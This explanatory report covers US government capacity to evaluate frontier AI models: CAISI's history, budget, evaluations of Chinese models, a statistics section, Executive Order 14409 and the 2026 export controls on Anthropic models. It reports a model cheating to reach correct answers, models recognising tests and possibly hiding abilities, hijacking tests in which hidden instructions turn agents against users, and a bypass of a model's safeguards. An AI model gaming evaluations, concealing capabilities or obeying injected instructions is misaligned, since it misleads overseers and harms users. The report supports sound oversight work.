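# Government capacity to test and oversee advanced AI: institutional designs that can win support from both parties and start work quickly

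## What is technical capacity for AI oversight, and how much does the US government have?

Technical capacity for AI oversight is what a government needs to judge an AI system without relying on the developer's claims. The systems that matter most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few private companies build these models and replace them every few months. Officials judge them by running evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, what it tends to do, and what a determined user can make it do.

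AI companies know far more about frontier models than the US government does. IFP, a Washington think tank, attributes this partly to competition, which leads companies to keep much of their knowledge secret, and partly to a shortage of officials who could use the knowledge that isn't secret. Briefings to policymakers are rare and usually vague. Nobody in government has the resources to answer some basic questions, such as whether the AI systems already running on its classified networks have exploitable flaws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the civilian office that is supposed to close this gap. It is a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.

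### The five parts of capacity

Capacity has five parts: people, computing and secure premises, access to models, legal powers, and a route to someone who can decide.

Testing advanced AI takes skilled people. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and work in steps, so testers must experiment to find the set-up that draws out its full ability. IFP explains that they must then read hundreds of pages of the model's working to see whether it solved a problem, brute-forced it, or failed because the question was faulty. Few people can do this, and AI companies also want to hire them. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, compares the ordinary federal salary ceiling of $195,200 with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers at AI companies. Recruits may also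 have to sell most of their shares in private technology firms.

Testing advanced AI requires secure computing more than it requires a large amount of computing. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 memo from the Federation of American Scientists, cites an estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train one large model. But certain tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. An office that holds the weights becomes a target for foreign intelligence services, and more so if it also holds the nuclear weapons data that some tests need. The memo concludes that the government cannot host a model's internals at acceptable risk without a sufficiently secure computing cluster.

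CAISI's agreements with developers let its testers use models before and after release, and the companies waive their terms of service so that testers may try to break the safeguards, according to March slides from NIST (2026). A May announcement by NIST (2026) adds that companies frequently provide versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. This matters because a model's refusal reveals little about what it could do if someone got past the safeguards. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that five developers had such agreements by then, with Google, Microsoft and xAI joining Anthropic and OpenAI, whose 2024 agreements the government had renegotiated.

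All of this access depends on companies' consent. CAISI works through voluntary agreements and has no legal power of its own to demand a model or records, require a company to report an accident, or delay a release. In its memo, FAS asked the White House to study where existing law falls short, rather than asking for such powers outright. It cited the subpoena power of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, as one possible template.

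A test result has no effect until it reaches someone with the authority to act on it. FAS wanted a law making the head of an enlarged CAISI the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to put warnings in the President's Daily Brief and to convene emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

A case from 2026 shows how the parts of technical capacity depend on one another. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model markedly better at carrying out cyberattacks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend the country's power, water and other critical systems, still had no access to it, IFP reports. Without access, CISA could not use whatever expertise it had to judge the model. Even with access from the first day, it would have needed staff who could build a realistic attack test and secure machines on which to try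 the model safely against the details of a real power grid. It would also have needed legal powers to avoid relying on the company's goodwill again for the next model. A finding that the model could break into grid controls would have protected people only if it reached an official able to delay wider release or get the utilities to patch their systems.

In practice, a government with only some of these parts can still learn something. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so testing one requires no agreement with its maker. CAISI evaluated one such model, the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. FAS also credits CAISI with consistently rigorous evaluations despite its small budget. But such a government will struggle to test the newest closed models, which are the ones that prompt the calls for oversight.

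### Five jobs that proposals tend to mix

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, compares AI oversight to car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the data and sets national standards. In AI, a body may test, inform the public or regulate without doing the other two. People think of these as a single activity because one agency does all three for cars.

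Testing produces findings about a model, while standard-setting produces agreed methods, such as a way of running a test so that two laboratories get comparable results. The AI standards that NIST helps to develop are voluntary. Checking whether a company has kept its promises is a separate task, which auditors do. In September 2026 President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and by early November, ABC News noted, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. More model testing would not settle whether they keep their promises, since a company with a harmless model can still break its word about how it guards the weights.

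Regulation attaches legal consequences to a finding or a failure. The administration has gone beyond voluntary arrangements at least once, when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Emergency response begins when something has gone wrong or is about to, and it needs people on call and a chain of command. The FAS memo puts it in a separate directorate from evaluation. CAISI's role is currently preparatory. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, describes a task of working with industry to include AI in existing response frameworks.

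CAISI tests models and helps write voluntary standards, but it does not regulate. The distinction matters politically because a legislator may support government testing of models but oppose licensing them, and a proposal that doesn't clearly separate the two can lose that legislator's vote.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the office as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, days after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe and trustworthy AI. Leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, but the institute continued to operate.

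In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and refocused it on national security risks and foreign AI. It remained part of NIST. A month later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommends more than 90 policies, over 25 of which name NIST. Much of CAISI's workload comes from that plan, although IFP points out that the plan's recommendations are not legally binding.

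By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's pages carry both acronyms, and CAISI remains the more familiar. The official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists six tasks:

- develop security guidelines and help industry with voluntary standards;
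- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries and follow the international competition;
- look for backdoors and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
- coordinate testing methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
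- represent American interests abroad, including against foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome.

That is a long list for an office with such unstable leadership. In April 2026 the department brought in Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. He lasted four days, according to a letter to Lutnick from Representative Ro Khanna (2026), a California Democrat. The department told The Daily Signal only that it had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). It replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had been sworn in only on June 30, took over as acting head (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). In November the office still had no permanent leader.

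Its line of command has also shifted. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, the administration planned in October to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement in which officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. Either arrangement would give CAISI more direct access to decision-makers, and some observers expect it to bring more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that those decision-makers could soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes.

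Concerns about buried findings had already surfaced in June, when Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter from the senator, a North Carolina Republican. He raised reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its results on frontier models, and asked that the research be published where possible. Khanna's letter in August complained of a similar silence about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. CAISI's page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16, and in early December NIST was advertising new CAISI guidance on incident response and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. But CAISI seems to have largely stopped publishing test results on particular models, which outsiders would need to check its judgement.

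The office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs roughly $350,000 a year in total, so the budget would pay for fewer than thirty people, with nothing left for computing. A temporary loan from a federal technology fund has eased the shortage somewhat. Some staff have also left.

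### Who else in government knows about AI

A good deal of the relevant expertise lies outside CAISI.

- The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, has an AI Security Center that works with industry on protecting advanced AI, and the agency leads the classified benchmarking of models' cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on voluntary pre-release review.
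- CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks, can issue binding directives to the agencies that run them, and supports the operators of critical infrastructure.
- The Energy Department's laboratories have nuclear expertise, classified computing and very large machines; operating the Oak Ridge computing facility alone costs an estimated $200 million to $300 million a year, at least twenty times CAISI's appropriation.
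- The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse for information on AI-related cyber vulnerabilities.

CAISI draws on these bodies through a taskforce it chairs, called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). In March 2026 the other members were the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and Defense, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. The taskforce lets a small office borrow specialists it could not hire, but probably does not let CAISI set their priorities. The Congressional Research Service does not list NIST among the agencies that Executive Order 14409 assigned to the classified benchmarking.

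### What CAISI rests on in law

Three instruments can give a federal office its work and its money, and they differ a great deal in how long they last.

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the agencies. It takes effect quickly and needs no vote, but the next president can cancel it with a signature, as happened to Order 14110. It also cannot provide new money. Order 14409 relies on existing appropriations, so the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how agencies will pay for things like the new clearinghouse, for which the Treasury requested no specific funding in its 2027 budget.

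An authorization is an act of Congress that creates a body or permits spending on it, usually with a list of duties and a ceiling on funds. Only another act can undo it. The money itself comes from an appropriation, a separate law that Congress normally passes for one fiscal year at a time. An authorized office can therefore go unfunded, and Congress can also fund an office for a year that no authorization covers.

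Congress had not authorized CAISI when a House committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill that would do so. Its name, duties and leadership came from the Commerce Secretary and a non-binding White House plan. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the office in fiscal 2026. That wording sets a maximum but guarantees no minimum. Mahmood, writing from a think tank friendly to the administration, wants Congress to authorize the office partly to protect its current mission from political turnover. He thinks the Biden administration imposed its own agenda on institutions of this kind, and that a later administration might try to do the same.

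## What does it take to test a frontier model in days or weeks?

A government can test a frontier model within a few weeks if it does the slow work before the model arrives. CAISI completed four recent evaluations between 7 and 36 days after the models came out. Negotiating access, writing test tasks and timing human experts on them can each take months, but testers can start all three without the new model. Only the later steps, above all getting the model to perform at its best and checking its safeguards, have to fit into the time the developer allows.

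### Work that can start before the model arrives

An access agreement specifies which version of the model the testers will receive, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. It should also specify whether the company may see the test questions and what the testers may publish. CAISI has standing agreements with five developers, so it should have less to negotiate with them at each release.

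The testers then choose a risk, because a month is too short to look for everything. They need a question that an experiment can answer, such as "Can this model, starting from one computer in a small company's network, take over the rest without human help?", rather than "Is this model dangerous?" They should also write down in advance which result would alarm them and which tests they will count. CAISI (2026) committed to a set of benchmarks, which are standard collections of test tasks, before it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. This protects it from the accusation that it picked the ones on which the model did badly.

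A usable task has a fixed starting point, a set of tools, a spending limit and an objective way to score the result. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model rewrites a small program in another programming language. Hidden checks then measure how much of the new version works. Some tasks take far more effort to build, such as "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path designed by experts.

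Testers also need a human baseline, a record of how people do on the same task. An expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026). An official can understand what it means for a model to do 20 hours of expert work alone, but "step 17 of 32" means little without that figure. Scores from earlier models make a cheaper baseline. By May 2026 CAISI had results for 35 models across 16 benchmarks, so it could compare a new model with them as soon as its scores came in.

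### Work that needs the model itself

When the model arrives, testers check that they are running it properly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own cloud servers, and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in the set-up.

Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best, usually takes longer. Small choices can change the scores. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies. On ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks from known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% in the July 8 report and 24% in another CAISI report two weeks later, probably because the set-up had changed. Since a better set-up might always exist, testers should read a capability score as a lower limit on what the model can do.

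Testers then run every task under the same spending limit. Software can grade much of this work, because an attack either works or fails. CAISI uses other AI models to grade free-text answers. People still have to read some transcripts to catch models that cheat. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the security company Irregular had caught GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, doing this. Counting only correct answers would have overstated the skill the model had shown.

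Safeguards need a separate test, on the version that the public gets. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, the model refused most of them, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. Testing only the openly malicious requests would have made the safeguards look fairly sound. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a model may comply with a request and still produce nothing useful.

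The testers then report to an official who can act on their findings and who needs to know what the model can do, which familiar model it resembles, how sure the testers are, and what they did not try. CAISI usually compares the new model with a known one. For example, it judged GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. Officials can use that comparison because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use.

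A test result applies to one version of a model in one set-up, so testers have to repeat part of the work when the developer changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. They can prepare by keeping a fixed set of tasks to rerun. After release, testers also need evidence from real use, but the methods for gathering it are immature. NIST held three workshops on monitoring released models and reported repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking (NIST, 2026).

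### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the model as a customer does | What users can already get from it; a refusal leaves its underlying ability unknown |
| Interface without safeguards | Run the same tasks with the developer's filters off | Roughly what the model could do for someone who got past the filters |
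| Internal reasoning and logs | Read the model's working and the record of its actions | Whether it solved a task, cheated, gave up or suspected a test |
| Model weights | Run, retrain and inspect a fixed copy on their own machines | What a thief, or anyone who downloads the model, could do with it |
| Evaluators inside the company | Watch how staff use unreleased models and check the controls on them | Whether the company's precautions work before release |

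Any agreement that uses the phrase "without safeguards" needs to define it precisely. Developers place filters, which CAISI calls system-level safeguards, around a model, and they also train the model itself to refuse requests. When CAISI tested the capabilities of American models for its GLM-5.2 report, the filters were off but the trained refusals were still in place. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do for someone who stole the weights and trained the refusals away.

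Another weakness of testing through a public interface is that the developer controls what runs behind it. CAISI did not query Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, and warned that tests run through them might give different results. UK AISI and CAISI could not avoid the developer's service when they tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, because its weights were not yet due out. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted.

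Access to the weights solves that problem and allows the deepest technical work, but a government needs secure computing to hold a closed model's weights. Testers also can't learn from the weights how the company's own staff use the model. They have to see inside the company for that, as the research organisation METR has done in a few cases, and they then depend on the company for what they see. An office that can choose its type of access should base the choice on the question it wants to answer. It needs the public version to learn whether safeguards hold against ordinary customers, and the weights or something close to them to learn what happens if someone steals the model.

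### CAISI's published evaluations

All the model evaluations on NIST's news list since the office was renamed CAISI in June 2025 are of Chinese models. So the models CAISI doesn't discuss publicly are mostly American, though American models' scores appear in these reports for comparison.

| Model | Released | CAISI's result | Days | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | 36 | Eight capability benchmarks, censorship, adoption |
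| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 8, 2026 | 22 | Nine capability benchmarks, security, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | 7 | One cyber benchmark and one simulated network |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | 34 | Cyber capabilities |

The days in the table run from release to result, so they may include time when nobody was working on the model. The GLM-5.2 figure slightly understates how long CAISI took to publish its result. CAISI (2026) dates the assessment's completion to July 8 but cites a stock-market value from July 17, so it was published at least nine days after completion.

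CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is the clearest example of a government checking a company's claims. DeepSeek reported results that matched those of American models about two months old. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so the model was unlikely to have been trained on their questions. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind American models.

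To get a single figure from nine benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. It gives each model *i* an ability θ<sub>i</sub> and each task *j* a difficulty δ<sub>j</sub>, and it assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p<sub>ij</sub> = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − δ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about fourteen times the odds of solving any task.

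Some of the benchmarks accounted for most of the gap. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On the private PortBench, they got 44% and 78%. In mathematics, the models were almost level. The eight-month estimate therefore depends on which five fields CAISI included and on its decision to weight them equally.

The GLM-5.2 report added tests of security and safeguards to what the DeepSeek report covered. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. In tests of hijacking, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to turn an AI agent against its user, none of 31 publicly known attacks worked on the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards on sensitive biology were weaker than those of the American models it tested. UK AISI separately found GLM-5.2 level with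 Opus 4.6 on its narrow cyber tasks, which makes the comparison in CAISI's report more credible.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 less broadly so that they could finish sooner, and published their results four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. The model reached step 17 of the attack in The Last Ones on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. They reported that their estimate of its overall cyber ability was less certain than their estimates for other models because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

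These evaluations had few visible consequences. The first in the series, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (CADE, *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*). Commerce Secretary Lutnick then warned that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). CAISI attached no recommendation to its results on DeepSeek V4 Pro or Kimi K3.

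The timing of CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.3 limited its usefulness. Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after that delay ended. The assessment could help defenders judge the threat, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. An analysis by Anthropic staff, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model's safeguards gave little protection. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to want a government's own result on the safeguards.

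### What a run of clean trials proves

Safeguard tests often end with no failures at all, and an official may read that as proof of safety. Suppose a safeguard fails in a fraction *p* of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05 for small *p* gives

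p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can rule out only failure rates above roughly 1%. To rule out rates above one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. In a product with millions of users, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would still produce hundreds of failures a day.

The same arithmetic applies to capabilities. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the most capable models achieved it in 20 on average. If the tasks are treated as independent trials, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%. Fewer attempts leave much more uncertainty. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

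The main weakness of these calculations is that they assume the trials are independent. Running thirty prompts ten times each gives less information than 300 independent trials, because a model that resists a prompt once will probably resist it again. The bound also covers only attempts like those in the test, while an attacker looks for an approach the testers missed. NIST wants evaluators to use explicit statistical models that account for dependence between trials. It tried one type on results from 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

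### A 30-day calendar

Executive Order 14409 has a 30-day window, which is a reasonable trial length for a single risk. The invented calendar below assumes that a developer offers an unreleased model to an office that wants to know whether the model could attack a company network. It also assumes that the office already has an agreement, tasks, baselines and scores for earlier models.

| Days | Work | Result |
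|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Connect to the model and reproduce some of the developer's scores | A set-up the testers can trust |
| 3–5 | Run the prepared tasks with standard tools | A first estimate, and an early warning if it is alarming |
| 6–14 | Try better prompts, tools and larger budgets | The best set-up found, fixed on day 14 |
| 15–19 | Run all tasks repeatedly and read transcripts | Final capability scores |
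| 15–21 | A second team tests the safeguards of the planned public version | A failure rate with its uncertainty |
| 22–24 | The company checks the draft for factual errors | A report ready for officials |
| 25 | Brief the official who can act | A decision or a request for changes |
| 26–29 | The company makes changes and testers rerun the fixed group of tasks | Evidence on whether the changes worked |
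| 30 | Send the final report | Findings, with a list of what nobody tested |

Suppose the model completes the simulated attack in four of ten attempts on day 5, and in seven of ten after the testers improve the set-up. An office that stopped on day 5 would have understated the danger. Meanwhile, the safeguard team tries to misuse the model 300 times and succeeds six times, so the safeguards fail in 2% of attempts. On day 25 the official asks for a fix, and the company supplies a new filter two days later.

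The testers now have time for only 100 more attempts, and the filter blocks them all. That result rules out only success rates above about 3%, so it doesn't show that the rate has fallen from the original 2%. Even if the filter had changed nothing, there would be about a 13% chance that all 100 attempts would fail. Showing that the rate had fallen below 1% would take 300 attempts without a success, so before the month begins, the office should reserve the machines and staff for a full retest.

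Some work, such as an uplift study, will not fit into the month. An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system improves people's performance, commonly by giving access to a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers. It requires recruitment, training and often weeks of tasks. An office can run these studies continuously on models already in use, then check whether a new model scores well above the last one it studied. Testing a second or third risk in the same month requires more people working in parallel.

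### The main scientific objections

**Models may recognise tests.** A model that does might behave better than in ordinary use, or hide an ability. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it thought it was being tested. GLM-5.2 responded differently to openly malicious requests than to step-by-step tasks, which is evidence that a test's appearance can change its result even if the model doesn't recognise the test.

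Testers try to counter this by making tasks resemble real work, reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. The problem affects reassuring results much more than alarming ones, because a model that suspects a test may appear less dangerous than it is. If a model builds a working attack during a test, it can build one, whatever it suspected at the time. Officials should therefore give more weight to alarming results, at least until testers can read a model's internal states more reliably.

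**Test tasks become less useful over time.** Public questions end up in training data, and models improve until the rest are too easy. All five models in CAISI's GLM-5.2 report scored at least 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, so that test could no longer distinguish between them. The most capable American models now complete nearly 90% of the steps in The Last Ones.

Private, newly written tasks are the best answer. PortBench supports this, because it exposed a large gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American models, one that public benchmarks had mostly hidden. But if an office keeps its tasks secret, outsiders have to trust its grading, and the office has to keep writing new tasks. Common methods would help outsiders judge the work without seeing the tasks, but these methods are only beginning to emerge, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark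 Evaluations*, a draft on how to run and report such tests.

**High scores may not mean harm.** The Last Ones has no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack path that its builders deliberately included. CAISI's biology safeguards test measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are accurate. A model could do well on both tests and still be of little use to a real attacker.

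Testers have good evidence about models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Fasano and colleagues report that Mythos Preview, which had the highest ExploitBench score in CAISI's July report, also helped defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Biology offers fewer real-world checks, so uplift studies are more important there. In November 2026 CAISI published a draft guide to these studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for super intelligence. The studies are slow enough that the model may be out of date before the results are in, and the volunteers working without it may have learned to use other AI tools in the meantime.

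**Some risks arise before release.** Developers use new models internally before releasing them, increasingly for AI research. IFP warns that faster automated research could widen the gap between internal and public models, leaving a company with capabilities that nobody outside has examined. It also cites recent cybersecurity incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI as evidence that developers already struggle to monitor and control new models. A test that starts 30 days before release can't prevent accidents that happen earlier, during internal use.

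Testers can address this only by starting earlier. They could examine a model when staff first use it widely, repeat the test as training continues, and place evaluators inside the company to check its controls. IFP also wants Congress to require incident reporting and transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated research. It concedes these risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence. But much of the missing evidence is inside the companies, and an office that sees each model only shortly before release would have difficulty collecting it.

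## How does the United States test models before release today?

No federal law requires a company to let anyone test a frontier model before release. Companies share their models with the government under two voluntary arrangements: CAISI's agreements with five developers, and a review process that President Trump ordered in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026. The new process covers only models' hacking ability, and the White House has kept its rules private. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, so participating companies now know that export controls can follow if they refuse a request.

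### What the order sets up

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a staged release for models that are unusually good at hacking. The developer gives such a model first to the government, then to "trusted partners" such as the operators of critical infrastructure, and only then to everyone else. This gives defenders time to find and patch flaws in their own systems before attackers can use the same model to find them.

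A classified test determines which models go through these stages. Officials had 60 days to develop a way of benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities" and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order assigns the determination to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The clause is loosely drafted: on a strict reading, the director determines the threshold, but the order doesn't say who decides whether a particular model has passed it. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), reads the clause as giving the director the final word, and notes that the director runs an intelligence agency rather than a civilian regulator.

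The developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before the trusted partners receive it, so offering five days would also comply with the order. The partners may get the model weeks before the public does, so testers could have more than 30 days before general release. The government and the developer choose the partners together. The partners' early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order contains no criteria for choosing among the companies that want it. It also has no rule for what happens after an alarming test result.

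Another clause prevents officials from reading this section of the order as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The clause limits only how this section is interpreted and does not promise that the government will never block a model. The order's general provisions preserve whatever powers agencies already have under other laws.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly lead the benchmarking and the framework for access. The Treasury also runs the new vulnerability clearinghouse, which coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and gets patches to the people who need them. CISA must also help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The lead agencies must consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency, on the whole scheme, but the order does not list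 NIST among the bodies the NSA director is to consult when deciding which models the review covers. CAISI, the government's civilian testing office, therefore has no guaranteed say in that decision.

### From Mythos to the signing

The order grew out of alarm about a single model, Mythos. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, along with its skill at exposing weaknesses in cyber defenses. According to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross joined the response, and the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more customers access. Bessent's involvement may explain why an order about hacking gives so much work to the Treasury.

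Officials considered other designs first. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that Cairncross's office met technology companies and trade groups in late April and discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of the models that federal, state and local governments use. By May, a draft order reportedly asked developers to share covered models for up to 90 days. Trump called off the signing on May 21. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) attributes this to his reported concern that the draft would hold American companies back against Chinese competitors.

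The version he signed twelve days later cut the review period from 90 days to 30. A 90-day review would have been a heavy burden on companies that replace their models every few months. Thirty days still gives prepared testers enough time to examine a single risk.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Anthropic said the government had ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. It had released Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5, only that week.

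The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export license and takes effect without public consultation. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
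- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both grounds are plausible, but the department applied them more broadly than it ever had. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration abandoned, had covered models' weights. This time the weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and the department treated using the model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had taken the opposite view of remote access to software. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. The military intelligence provision also concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals from anywhere.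 An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The government lifted the controls so soon afterwards that the case may never settle these questions.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks said it refused. Anthropic said the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. An official gave Axios another reason for the order, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems.

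Testers could have narrowed this disagreement by running the same attack tasks on GPT-5.5 and on Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed. If the two models had scored about the same, withdrawing Fable 5 alone would have done little to stop attackers. Neither side cites such a government test in the accounts that Rozenshtein relays. The government's strongest intervention in the industry up to that point seems to have begun with a private company's demonstration, although officials may also have had classified evidence.

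The controls ended in two steps. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Quartz (2026) put the group at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. On June 30, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day. It restored Mythos 5 only to American organizations that the government had approved, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. The government therefore kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 after lifting the controls.

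### The unpublished framework

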